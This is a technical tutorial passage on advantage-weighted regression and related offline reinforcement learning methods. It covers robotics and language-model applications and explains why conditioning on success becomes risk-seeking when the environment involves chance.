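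## Advantage-weighted regression and learning from stored data

Reward-weighted regression collects new samples every round and discards the old ones. This is wasteful when a robot has to produce each sample, and impossible when a developer has only a log of past attempts. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) adapts the method to stored data by keeping old samples and weighting each action by how much better it turned out than usual in the same situation. The target is again a tilted distribution, but the policy being tilted is now whatever policy produced the data.

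### The advantage

The behaviour policy, μ, is the policy that produced the data, and it takes the place of the base model. Q(s, a) is again the expected return (total future reward) for action a in state s, now with μ making the later choices. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions that μ takes in s. The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

In the four-answer example, V is 0.55, so the advantages are −0.55 for the first answer, 0.45 for B and C, and 1.45 for D. The average advantage under μ is zero in every state.

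### From a KL limit to weighted regression

Let J(π) be the average return of policy π over a whole episode. Peng and colleagues start from an exact formula for how much π improves on μ:

J(π) − J(μ) = the sum of the advantages in an episode, averaged over episodes played by π

This holds because an action's advantage is, on average, the reward it earns plus the value of the next state minus the value of the current one. When we add these up along an episode, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value of the starting state. The starting state's value averages J(μ).

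The formula uses the states that π visits, but the data contain the states that μ visited. Peng and colleagues substitute the second for the first, which is accurate to first order if the two policies are close. To keep them close, they limit the average KL(π‖μ), and then turn the limit into a penalty with strength β. In each state, the policy has to maximise

E_π[A] − β KL(π‖μ)

This is the RLHF objective with the advantage as the reward and μ as the base model, so the earlier proof gives the optimum:

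π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp(A(s, a)/β) / Z(s)

A single network has to approximate π* in every state. Peng and colleagues minimise the forward KL, KL(π*‖π), which means maximising the average of log π(a|s) under π*. They can't sample from π*, but the stored actions are samples from μ, and weights make up the difference. If we ignore Z(s), training maximises

the average over the data of exp(A(s, a)/β) × log π(a|s)

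This is supervised learning on the stored actions, with a weight on each one.

Reverse KL would require the probability that μ gave each action, which the data usually don't record. One could train a second network to estimate it, but *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) found that such a network fitted the data less and less well as new experience arrived, and suggests that this is why methods relying on one improved slowly.

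### Lucky states

Suppose a robot has to push a box to a goal, and the box starts either near the goal or far from it, equally often. It can push slowly or fast. Fast is better by 1 from both starting points, but the behaviour policy mostly pushed slowly when the box was near:

| Start | Push | Share of data | Return | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Slow | 45% | 10 | −0.1 |
| Near | Fast | 5% | 11 | 0.9 |
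| Far | Slow | 5% | 0 | −0.9 |
| Far | Fast | 45% | 1 | 0.1 |

In the extreme case, the policy network can't tell the two starts apart and has to use the same probabilities for both. Slow pushes make up half of the data. If we weight each push by exp(return), with β = 1, the network learns to push slowly 77% of the time. It favours the worse action because that action usually came with a lucky start in the data. If we weight by exp(advantage) instead, the network pushes slowly 41% of the time.

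A network that treats the two starts separately would learn the same policy whether the weights used raw returns or advantages, because V(s) is constant within a state and cancels. But with raw returns it would hardly train on the far start, because the near start gets about 10,000 times as much total weight. Subtracting V(s) brings the average weights for the two starts to 1.06 and 1.04.

These average weights are the normalisers Z(s), so in this example dropping Z(s) does little harm once we have subtracted V(s). *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) describes the subtraction as an approximate normalisation of each state. The approximation gets worse when β is small. At the β of 0.05 that Peng and colleagues use, the average weights in the example would be 6.6 million for the near start and 6.7 for the far one. Capping every weight at 20, as they do to keep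 training stable, reduces the near start's average to 2.1 and leaves the far one's at 6.7.

The cap also changes the target. With β = 0.05, every advantage above 0.15 gets the same weight, so the method tilts towards higher advantages only up to that level and acts as a filter above it. One exact update can multiply an action's odds against an average action by at most 20.

Nair and colleagues tried restoring the normaliser, Z(s), by estimating it from ten sampled actions per state. Their method then succeeded 84% of the time at turning a pen, but never at opening a door or moving an object. Without the normaliser, it succeeded 98%, 95% and 54% of the time on the same three tasks. They suspect that noise in the estimates lowered the success rates, so the result is a reason to be wary of estimating Z(s) from a few samples, but it doesn't show whether the exact value would help.

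### One action per state

Practice also differs from the derivation because stored data rarely show two different actions in exactly the same state. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) proves that if every state appears with only one action, the update converges to copying the data. The best fit gives the one recorded action a probability of 1, whether its weight is 0.01 or 20.

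The paper demonstrates this with a game in which the state is a row of N bits. The player flips one bit per turn for five turns, gaining a point for turning a 0 into a 1 and losing a point for the reverse. Advantage-weighted regression began to fail at N = 8, and with 20 to 30 bits it struggled to flip even a single zero. The paper's own version, which samples several actions per state and scores them with a learned Q, still did well at N = 30, where there are about five billion states.

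In robotics data, almost every state appears only once, with a single action, but the method still works. Training must therefore be weighing actions from similar states against each other, which happens only because the network can't or doesn't fit each state separately. Nair and colleagues argue that the normaliser can be ignored because it affects only how much each state counts. This argument is weaker when each state has one action, because the weights as a whole then affect only how much each state counts.

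### The original experiments

Peng and colleagues compared their method with others on standard simulated control tasks. Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns a Q function from stored data, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO) follows the reward gradient using fresh data. These are the average returns of the final policies over five runs:

| Task | Reward-weighted | PPO | SAC | Advantage-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
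| Ant | 181 | 1,161 | 5,909 | 5,067 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 4,920 | 9,297 | 9,136 |
| Hopper | 605 | 1,391 | 2,769 | 3,405 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 695 | 8,048 | 4,996 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 2,617 | 5,805 | 5,813 |
| LunarLander | 185 | 121 | – | 229 |

Advantage weighting beat reward weighting by a wide margin on every task except LunarLander, where the gap was smaller. It came close to SAC or outperformed it on most tasks, but generally needed more samples.

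Advantage-weighted regression differs from reward-weighted regression in several ways, so Peng and colleagues also removed its components one by one. Reusing old data and subtracting V(s) mattered most. Replacing the smoothed estimate of the return with the plain recorded return hurt performance less, and the method stayed competitive on some tasks.

In a further experiment, simulated characters learned to imitate recorded movements, with a maximum score of 1. On a humanoid cartwheel, advantage weighting scored 0.78, a highly tuned PPO 0.76 and reward weighting 0.03. On a dog trot, all three scored 0.86. PPO looks much stronger here than in the table above, so tuning may explain some of its deficit there. Reward weighting seems to work for steady gaits but fail on acrobatics.

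The last experiment used fixed datasets, each containing a million time steps from a policy already trained with SAC. Advantage-weighted regression matched or beat the policy that had produced the data, and did about as well as two more complicated algorithms designed for fixed datasets. PPO did poorly, and simply copying the actions in the data often beat SAC and similar methods. A learned Q function is unreliable for actions that are missing from the data, and SAC will choose such actions if their estimated values are too high, whereas advantage-weighted regression trains only on actions in the data.

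### A fixed prior and a moving prior

With fixed data, the prior is always the policy that produced them. Further training brings the network closer to π*, but π* stays the same. If new data replace the old in every round, the prior changes each time and the policy approaches a pure maximiser, as in the previous section. A buffer that keeps old data gives a result between these two, because its prior is a mixture of past policies.

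We can compare these in the four-answer example by tracking the probability of D under exact updates with β = 1:

| Rounds | Fixed data | New data added, all kept | Only the newest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.9996 |

The middle column also tends to 1, but slowly, because the prior still includes the early data. Peng and colleagues add about 2,000 samples per round to a buffer of 50,000, so their prior is roughly the average of the last 25 policies. When they varied the buffer from 5,000 to 500,000 samples, small buffers made training unstable, and large ones made it steadier but sometimes slower, as we would expect if the buffer size controls how fast the prior changes.

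The same algorithm can therefore produce either a policy one update step away from its data or one close to a maximiser. Each update uses the same equation in both cases, so we need to know where the data came from in each round to tell which we have.

A developer with fixed data could imitate ten rounds by dividing β by ten. But in the example, the policy would then depend almost entirely on the 5% of the data that contain D, and on the estimated advantages being right. With fresh data, the developer sees how D performs each time the policy uses it more.

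### Related methods

The idea of limiting each update goes back at least to *Relative Entropy Policy Search* (Peters, Mülling and Altün, 2010), which argued that unrestricted policy improvements often lose information and converge too early, and proposed a limit on that loss. *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (MPO; Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) developed a version for deep networks. MPO samples several actions per state from the current policy, weights them by exp(Q/β), and chooses β each round to meet a fixed KL limit. Sampling several actions avoids the problem of having only one per state, but it relies on Q for actions that may not be in the data.

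Later methods mostly kept the stored actions and changed how they estimate the advantage:

| Method | Prior | Weight on an action |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-weighted regression | Latest policy | Transformed return |
| Relative entropy policy search | Latest policy | Exponential of a one-step error that resembles an advantage |
| MPO | Latest policy | exp(Q/β) |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Stored data | exp(A/β), with A measured against the data's average |
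| AWAC | Stored data | exp(A/β), with A measured against the latest policy |
| Critic-regularised regression | Stored data | As in AWAC, or 1 if A is positive and 0 otherwise |
| Implicit Q-learning | Stored data | exp(A/β), with A measured against the better actions in the data |

AWAC, the method of Nair and colleagues, first trains on stored data and then adds new experience. On the three hand-manipulation tasks, the stored data came from 25 human demonstrations and 500 attempts by a policy that copied them. A policy trained to copy all of this data succeeded 76% of the time at turning the pen, 0% at opening the door and 1% at moving the object. AWAC reached the 98%, 95% and 54% reported above after also collecting its own experience, which shows that a moving prior matters when the original policy almost never succeeds.

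Critic-regularised regression has an exponential version, which tilts the data's policy, and a yes-or-no version, which filters it by keeping only actions with a positive advantage. Wang and colleagues tested both on nine simulated control tasks with fixed data. Filtering did better on six, for instance scoring 860 to tilting's 664 on swinging up a pole, and tilting did better on the other three, including the hardest, a running humanoid (586 to 412). So neither target is generally better, even with the same data and the same way of learning Q.

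### Better advantages from the same data

Fixing the prior can still leave the weights too low for useful actions. Suppose one stored route goes from the start of a maze to the middle, and another from the middle to the exit. No stored route covers both halves, and most routes through the middle wander off. The behaviour policy's value for the middle is low because it averages over these routes, so an action that leads there gets little weight.

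*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) replaces the average with an expectile, which gives errors above the estimate more weight than errors below it, with the asymmetry set by a parameter τ. In the four-answer example, the estimated value is 0.55 at τ = 0.5 (the ordinary average), 0.99 at τ = 0.9 and 1.75 at τ = 0.99, and it approaches the best reward, 2, as τ approaches 1. The method passes these optimistic values backwards through the maze without evaluating any action outside the data, then extracts a policy by advantage-weighted regression.

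Kostrikov and colleagues give total scores on nine locomotion datasets and six datasets in which a four-legged robot has to cross a maze:

| Method | Locomotion | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | 467 | 100 |
| AWAC | 451 | 108 |
| One-step improvement | 685 | 125 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 692 | 378 |

The one-step method learns the behaviour policy's values and uses them to improve the policy once. That is almost enough for locomotion, where many stored runs are already good, but not for mazes, where the robot has to combine parts of bad runs. AWAC uses the same prior and exponential form as implicit Q-learning, but it does no better than copying on locomotion and barely better on mazes. Much of the difference between AWAC's results and implicit Q-learning's probably comes from how well each method estimates advantages.

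On the mazes, another million steps of data it collected itself raised AWAC's total score only from 107.7 to 108.3, while implicit Q-learning's rose from 370 to 474. A moving prior brings the policy close to a reward maximiser only if the policy sometimes takes the right actions and the method gives it credit for them.

Implicit Q-learning's ideal policy still multiplies the data's action probabilities in each state by exp(A/β), so it can't choose an action that never appears in the data for that state.

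### Robots in 2025 and 2026

Recent uses of weighted regression are mostly in robotics, often with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Many of these models generate actions gradually, with no convenient formula for the actions' probabilities, so policy gradients are awkward to use. Weighted regression needs only the model's usual training loss and a weight on each example.

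Some projects keep the data fixed. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) combines implicit Q-learning with advantage-weighted regression to improve on imperfect hand-designed controllers. *OGPO* (2026) uses AWAC-style weights but also continues ordinary supervised training on successful demonstrations. This adds a second pull towards demonstrated behaviour, meant to keep the robot's movements feasible and keep it following instructions.

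Other methods collect fresh data. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) mixes demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and human interventions, and computes the weights from two learned values, one for viability and one for efficiency. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), the behaviour policy is typically the mixture of all past policies, as in the middle column of the table of rounds.

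If the advantage estimates are wrong, the weights will be wrong too. *ALOE* (2026) shows this on a phone-assembly task, where some ways of estimating the advantage gave high scores to moments when the gripper closed on nothing. Its own estimate, from a learned Q function, instead gave higher scores to approaching and grasping the part.

*Learning to Fold* (2026), a prizewinning entry in a clothes-folding contest, applies the weights when it selects training examples. It limits the advantage to between −2 and 2 and draws each video frame with probability proportional to the exponential of the result, so the best frames are about 55 times as likely to enter a batch as the worst. On average this trains the policy towards the same target as weighting the loss, but the computer rarely loads bad frames. The model also predicts things such as whether the attempt will succeed. For these predictions,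 the developers correct for the uneven sampling so that the predictions reflect how often things really happen.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, chose conditioning instead for their π*0.6 model, arguing that advantage-weighted regression discards or heavily down-weights much of the data. They label every stored action by whether its advantage is high enough to count as an improvement, and train the model on all the actions with their labels. At run time they condition the model on the "improvement" label.

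By Bayes' rule, this request produces the behaviour policy conditioned on improvement. If any positive advantage counts as improvement, the target in the four-answer example is the filtered distribution, which excludes only A. The yes-or-no version of critic-regularised regression has the same target if it uses the same advantages, but it never trains on A, while the labelled model trains on A as an example of what not to do. Since the ideal policy is the same, whether training on A helps depends on how well the network generalises.

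Amin and colleagues can also strengthen the condition by raising the likelihood of improvement to a power. Their full method more than doubled the number of tasks the robot completed per hour on some of the hardest jobs, and the robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. The method also includes human corrections and repeated data collection, so these results don't isolate the benefit of conditioning over weighting.

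### Language models

*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) trains a language model to ask useful questions in a conversation. At each point in the conversation, it weights each question in a fixed, prewritten set by exp(advantage/β), which the paper notes is advantage-weighted regression. Because the questions never change, the trained model stays one update away from the process that wrote them.

The advantage is the question's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the effective penalty strength β times the standard deviation, so it varies between groups even when β is fixed. In a group of two, the better question gets practically the same weight whether its reward is higher by 0.01 or by 1. The division makes rewards on different scales comparable, but it also trains the model to strongly favour one of two questions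 that are almost equally good.

Large-scale training on reasoning also uses slightly old data, because the model keeps changing while other machines are still generating answers. Developers often correct for this by multiplying each update by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's, but this can let a few answers dominate. *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) studies regression objectives that omit the ratio, and finds that their target is sensitive to how one normalises the advantage. It recommends subtracting the group's average reward and then adding β. These objectives are less like advantage-weighted regression than their formulas suggest, because adding a constant to every advantage wouldn't change the target in advantage-weighted regression.

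## When the environment involves chance

A robot that throws a ball, or a language model that queries a search engine, controls only part of what happens next. Conditioning on success therefore selects for good luck as well as good actions, but a policy can copy only the actions. As a result, conditioning and KL-penalised maximisation can favour opposite actions, even though they share an optimum when a model chooses its whole output.

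### One optimality variable per step

Levine sets up the multi-step problem as a graphical model, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and the arrows show what it depends on. At step t the agent is in state s_t and takes action a_t. The next state depends on both, through probabilities p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) known as the dynamics. Each step also has its own optimality variable, which depends on the state and the action:

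P(yes at step t) = exp(r(s_t, a_t)/β)

As before, every reward must be zero or negative, which we can arrange by subtracting the largest reward from each. Levine assumes a uniform base policy, since any other can be absorbed into the reward, but we will write π0 explicitly.

Now condition on a "yes" at every step. The chances multiply, so the rewards add up. A trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions, has the posterior probability

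p(s_1) × [product over steps of π0(a_t|s_t) p(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)] × exp(total reward/β) / Z

This is the tilted distribution again, with a trajectory in place of an answer.

A policy π that acts in the real environment produces trajectories with the same starting probabilities and dynamics, but with π in place of π0. If we measure the KL divergence from its trajectories to the posterior, the starting probabilities and dynamics cancel:

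KL(trajectories of π ‖ posterior) = log Z − (1/β) × [expected total reward − β × expected sum of KL(π‖π0) over the steps]

So maximising the penalised reward always brings the policy's distribution over trajectories as close to the posterior as possible. If the dynamics are deterministic, the two can match exactly from any given starting state, because only the actions vary. A policy that chooses actions with their posterior probabilities reproduces the posterior, so exact conditioning and KL-penalised maximisation give the same policy.

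### Luck in the posterior

With random dynamics, the posterior changes the odds of events that the agent doesn't control. Let V(s') be β times the log of the chance that every later variable is "yes", starting from state s'. By Bayes' rule,

p(s' | s, a, all yes) = p(s'|s, a) × exp(V(s')/β) / (average of exp(V/β) over the possible next states)

Conditioning on success makes favourable next states more likely than they are in the real environment. No policy can reproduce these altered transition probabilities, so the divergence stays above zero. The posterior's action probabilities are suited to the altered transitions and can be a bad choice under the real ones.

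We can compute those probabilities by working backwards from the last step. Let Q(s, a) be the same quantity as V, but after the agent has chosen action a. Then

V(s) = β log [average of exp(Q(s, a)/β) over actions from π0]

π(a|s) = π0(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

If action a always leads to the same next state s', Q(s, a) is simply r(s, a) + V(s'). This is a soft version of the Bellman equation, the standard rule that an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. If the next state is random, exact conditioning gives

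Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + β log [average of exp(V(s')/β) over next states]

When β is small compared with the differences in V, the best possible next state dominates this log-average-exp. Levine calls the resulting behaviour risk-seeking, because an action can be rated highly if it has some chance of a very high reward, even when terrible outcomes are far more likely.

Levine also explains the error by noting that exact conditioning solves the problem of an agent that can change the dynamics as well as its own actions, and is penalised for changing either. It makes sense for such an agent to remove the bad outcomes of risky actions, but a real agent can't.

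### Holding the dynamics fixed

The repair is to keep the true dynamics and fit only the policy. We then look for the policy whose trajectories are closest to the posterior, which, by the formula above, is the policy with the highest penalised reward. At the last step this is the one-step problem we have already solved, so the answer is a tilted policy. At earlier steps, the future enters the objective through its expected value, and the backward rule becomes

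Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + average of V(s') over next states

The formulas for V and π stay the same. The repair only replaces a log-average-exp with an average, which gives the soft Bellman backup. Levine calls this structured variational inference, which means approximating a posterior by the closest member of a restricted family.

The penalised reward, divided by β, is still a lower bound on the log-probability of "yes" at every step, as it was for KL-penalised fine-tuning. But when chance affects the outcome, no policy makes the bound exact. Levine finds the fix of holding the environment's dynamics constant slightly unsatisfying because it departs from plain inference in the graphical model.

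### A gamble

Suppose an agent chooses once between a safe action and a risky one. The safe action gives a reward of 2. The risky action gives a reward of 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0, so its expected reward is 1. The base policy picks each action half the time, and β is 1.

For exact conditioning, we multiply the probability of each outcome by exp(reward) and rescale:

| Outcome | Base probability | Weight | Posterior |
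|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, pays 2 | 0.50 | 7.39 | 0.33% |
| Risky, pays 10 | 0.05 | 22,026 | 99.63% |
| Risky, pays 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.04% |

The agent gambles 99.7% of the time. Nearly all of those gambles win in the posterior, where the average reward is 9.97, but in reality only a tenth of them win, so the policy earns an average of 1.00.

The repaired method averages each action's return over the chance outcomes before exponentiating. The risky action has an expected return of 1 and the safe action 2, so the odds in favour of the safe action are e² to e¹, and the agent picks it 73% of the time. If we instead condition on a return of exactly 10, the agent always takes the risky action, because the safe action never returns 10.

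| Policy | Gambles | Average reward | Reward minus KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Exact conditioning, β = 1 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Conditioned on a return of 10 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| KL-penalised maximisation, β = 1 | 27% | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Pure maximiser | 0% | 2.00 | 1.31 |

Exact conditioning has made the agent worse than it was before the update. The log-average-exp of the reward for the risky action is 7.70, while the true average is 1. We can recover the 7.70 from Levine's picture, in which the agent can improve its luck by accepting a KL penalty. Raising the chance of winning from 10% to 99.96% brings the average reward to almost 10, and subtracting the KL penalty of 2.30 leaves 7.70.

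If losing the gamble gave a reward of −1,000 instead of 0, the agent under exact conditioning would still gamble 99.7% of the time, because the losing outcome already has almost no weight. The KL-penalised agent would practically never gamble.

The disagreement also gets worse as β shrinks. Exact conditioning favours the gamble whenever β is below about 6.6 and always gambles in the limit as β goes to zero, while KL-penalised maximisation favours the safe action at every β and always chooses it in the limit. In the four-answer example, both methods approached the pure maximiser as β shrank. Here, exact conditioning approaches the action with the best possible outcome, and only the repaired version approaches the action with the best average outcome.

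### Conditioning that survives chance

Russo proves that, even when the dynamics are random, a policy conditioned exactly on a pass-or-fail outcome succeeds at least as often as the original policy from every state.

The gamble is consistent with this, because the policy did get better at producing the event we conditioned on. To turn the exponential weights into probabilities, we subtract 10 from every reward, so that the coin comes up "yes" with probability exp(reward − 10). The coin comes up "yes" 5% of the time under the base policy and 10% under the new policy. But a high chance of "yes" doesn't guarantee a high average reward, because the coin is about 3,000 times as likely to come up "yes" for a reward of 10 as for a reward of 2.

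Russo's remedy is to decide success by flipping a coin whose chance of "yes" is proportional to the reward. If that chance is reward/10, the safe action succeeds 20% of the time and the risky one 10%. Conditioning on success then picks the safe action two-thirds of the time, and the average reward rises from 1.50 to 1.67. With this linear likelihood, which is the one used in reward-weighted regression, Russo's guarantee applies to the average reward itself.

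We can also get the KL-penalised policy by conditioning if the coin depends only on the action's *average* reward. If the chance of "yes" is exp(2 − 2) for the safe action and exp(1 − 2) for the gamble, conditioning on "yes" gives the safe action a probability of 73%. Conditioning on this coin doesn't change the gamble's odds of winning, because the coin doesn't depend on how the gamble turned out.

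With pass-or-fail rewards, the difference is subtler. Suppose an agent can use either of two tools, which succeed 90% and 60% of the time, and initially uses them equally often. Conditioning on success raises the better tool's share of uses from 50% to 60%. Exact conditioning with exponential weights never raises it above 60%, however small β gets. KL-penalised maximisation uses the better tool 95% of the time at β = 0.1, and almost always at much smaller values. So the earlier result, that the penalised optimum approaches the filtered distribution as β shrinks, depends on each answer being either always right or always wrong.

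### Asking for a high return

The best evidence on these failures comes from return-conditioned learning. A developer trains a model on a log of past episodes to predict each action from the state and the episode's total reward, or return. At run time, the developer gives the model a high return as input and lets it act. The best-known version is the Decision Transformer, from 2021.

With unlimited data, the policy for a requested return g is

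π(a | s, g) = π0(a|s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

where π0 is the policy that produced the log. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, proved that this policy comes close to the requested return under certain conditions:

- The requested return occurs in the data with probability at least α from every starting state.
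- The dynamics and rewards are almost deterministic, departing from fixed values with probability at most ε at each step.
- The request goes down by the reward received at each step.

For an episode of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy then falls short of the request by at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a deterministic environment, ε is zero, and conditioning on the best achievable return gives an optimal policy if that return appears in the data. If we rescale the gamble's rewards to between 0 and 1, ε is 0.1 and α is 0.05, so the bound is 2.2, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible reward is 1.

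Asking for a lower return sometimes fixes the problem. In the gamble, asking for a return of 2 makes the agent play safe every time. But the developer has to know that 2 is the right number, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example in which no requested return works. In one version, there are two actions. The good one gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99 and the bad one with probability 0.01, but the logged policy took the good action only 1% of the time. Successes therefore come equally often from both actions, so asking for a return of 1 produces a policy that picks each half the time. Its average return is 0.50, while the best policy averages 0.99.

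This failure is much milder than the gamble. The logged policy earned about 0.02, and conditioning improved it 25-fold, as we would expect from Russo's guarantee. A second round of conditioning, on fresh data from the new policy, would produce a policy that picks the good action 99% of the time.

High thresholds are more dangerous because they can select for variance. Russo considers 100 slot machine arms with payouts between 0 and 1. One reliably pays around 0.9, and the other 99 average 0.5 but tend to pay close to 0 or 1. If success means a payout above 0.8, the reliable arm succeeds 92% of the time and a typical volatile arm about 30%, so conditioning helps. If success means a payout above 0.99, the reliable arm succeeds 1.5% of the time and a typical volatile arm 6.4%, so conditioning favours the volatile arms.

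Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, tested trained models in three environments with chance. In the simplest, one action always pays 1, and another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. A model asked for a return of 1 should, by Bayes' rule, pick the losing gamble a third of the time. They also used the sliding-tile game 2048 and a game of Connect Four against an opponent that, with probability 20%, never plays in the rightmost column. These are the best average scores, where 1 is the maximum:

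| Environment | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | Paster and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-learning estimates the average value of each action and doesn't condition on returns. In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million frames than with 5% of them, which is good evidence that the problem was the target and not the training.

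Paster and colleagues prove that a return-conditioned model reliably achieves a goal if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. The same condition separates Levine's deterministic and random cases. Their method, ESPER, therefore sorts episodes into clusters and conditions the model on the average return of an episode's cluster instead of the episode's own return. It trains the clustering so that knowing an episode's cluster doesn't help to predict the next state. In the gamble, the clusters would be "played safe", with an average of 2, and "gambled", with an average of 1. The model couldn't be conditioned on a return of 10, because no cluster averages 10.

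ESPER needs a decent model of the dynamics, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) also conditions only on what the agent controls. It guarantees that policies achieve the return they are conditioned on, and it beat ordinary return conditioning in highly random environments. But it still couldn't combine the good parts of different episodes.

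That last weakness does not depend on chance. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic environment in which the right first move leads to larger rewards that the logged policy rarely collected. Requesting a total reward of 5 makes the wrong first move about 98 times as likely as the right one. The right move becomes the more likely one only when the requested total exceeds half the number of steps, and in a 20-step environment at most one logged episode in 10 billion has such a return. On standard robotics benchmarks without random dynamics, methods that learn values, including implicit Q-learning, beat return conditioning on most datasets. Return conditioning did well on a small set of human demonstrations that were good but not optimal.

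Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, study methods that repeat three steps: label each attempt with the goal it happened to reach, retrain, and collect new attempts. The Decision Transformer is essentially one round of this. They prove that the process converges to optimal behaviour in deterministic environments and, under some further conditions, stays close to optimal if the environment is close enough to deterministic. For some random environments, however, an arbitrarily small change in the odds can make performance jump. Russo's guarantee doesn't rule this out, since it assumes one fixed definition of success, whereas these methods pool attempts at many goals. The proofs cover finite environments with exact updates, so they give little indication of how large the jumps are for trained networks.

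### Chance and ignorance

So far, the odds the agent faces have been fixed facts about the world. An agent can also be uncertain because it hasn't learned something yet, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, argue that control as inference leaves out this kind of uncertainty, even after Levine's repair.

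An example with N actions and many rounds illustrates this. One action is known to give a reward of 1, and another gives either +2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability. The rest give very slightly less than 1. The best plan is to try the unknown action once. In the bad case this loses 3 compared with taking the known action, and in the good case it reveals an action that gives 2 in every later round.

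A method that uses only average rewards scores the unknown action at 0 and the others at about 1. With ten actions and β = 1, it tries the unknown action 3.9% of the time. At β = 0.1 it does so about once in 200,000 rounds, and it learns nothing until it does. O'Donoghue and colleagues measure the expected total loss compared with knowing the best action from the start. This loss is 1.5 for the best plan and 2 for Thompson sampling, which draws one possible world at random from the agent's beliefs and acts as if it were true. For soft Q-learning, which is based on the soft Bellman backup, the loss grows in proportion to the number of actions even at the best β, and typically grows exponentially at other values.

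Their remedy, K-learning, brings back the log-average-exp but applies it only to the agent's uncertainty about an action's value, and still takes an ordinary average over genuine chance. At β = 1, the unknown action is worth log(½e² + ½e⁻²), or 1.33, more than the known action's 1. The agent tries the unknown action 13% of the time at β = 1 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. The same optimism was harmful in the gamble, but it is useful here because one try reveals the action's value, whereas playing the gamble never improves its odds.

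In a harder test, the agent crosses a grid and finds the only reward if it moves right at every step, so random exploration takes exponentially long. K-learning and Thompson sampling worked on large grids, with both exact tables and neural networks, while soft Q-learning didn't. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that methods based on control as inference work very well where exploration isn't the bottleneck. They object partly to the terminology, since what these methods call the "posterior probability of optimality" isn't the probability that an action is optimal.

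### Single responses, tools and conversations

When a language model writes one response to a prompt, the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token. Sampling makes the response random, but that randomness belongs to the policy. Russo points out that the success-conditioned policy therefore reproduces the successful texts in their exact proportions, with no luck left over. Random prompts do no harm either, because the model sees the prompt before it acts. The remaining way in for chance is the reward. A reward model gives each text a fixed score, but if developers used raw ratings from individual people, exponential weights would favour responses that a few raters love. (Advantage weights built from single sampled returns have the same bias.)

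When an agent uses tools or talks to people, its environment can involve chance. Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, give an objective for a model that alternates between reasoning and running code. The model chooses its actions, the environment returns observations, and the KL penalty applies only to the actions. The objective averages over the observations, so it is Levine's repaired version. This approach raised a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model's score on a standard mathematics benchmark from 46.1% with supervised fine-tuning alone to 51.2%. But a code interpreter usually gives the same output for the same program, so this isn't much of a test of over-optimism.

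Conversations, live websites and search results are better examples of chance. Chance matters here even if the world isn't fundamentally random. If two users send identical messages but want different things, the same reply may succeed with one and fail with the other, and the model's input contains nothing to distinguish them.

Xiong and colleagues also mask the observations during training, so that the model doesn't learn to generate the tool's half of the transcript. Masking stops the model from learning false odds for the tool, but it isn't the repair, because it doesn't change which transcripts the developer selected. If we weight whole transcripts of the gamble by exp(reward) and mask the outcomes, 99.7% of the weight still falls on transcripts in which the agent gambled.

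*Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) is the most direct recent study of this. It derives several training methods for language-model agents from control as inference and compares their risk sensitivity. It finds that GRPO is risk-neutral and that exponential weighting is risk-seeking without limit. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and the paper's own method are both risk-seeking only to a bounded degree.

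Their method is for agents in settings such as live services, where a developer can't restart from the same state to collect a group of attempts. It stores past attempts, repeatedly draws a small batch of C from them, and trains on the K with the highest returns. This adapts the cross-entropy method, a search procedure that keeps the best-scoring samples and refits to them. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) had already placed that procedure in Levine's framework, as conditioning on a return above a threshold instead of using an exponential of the return.

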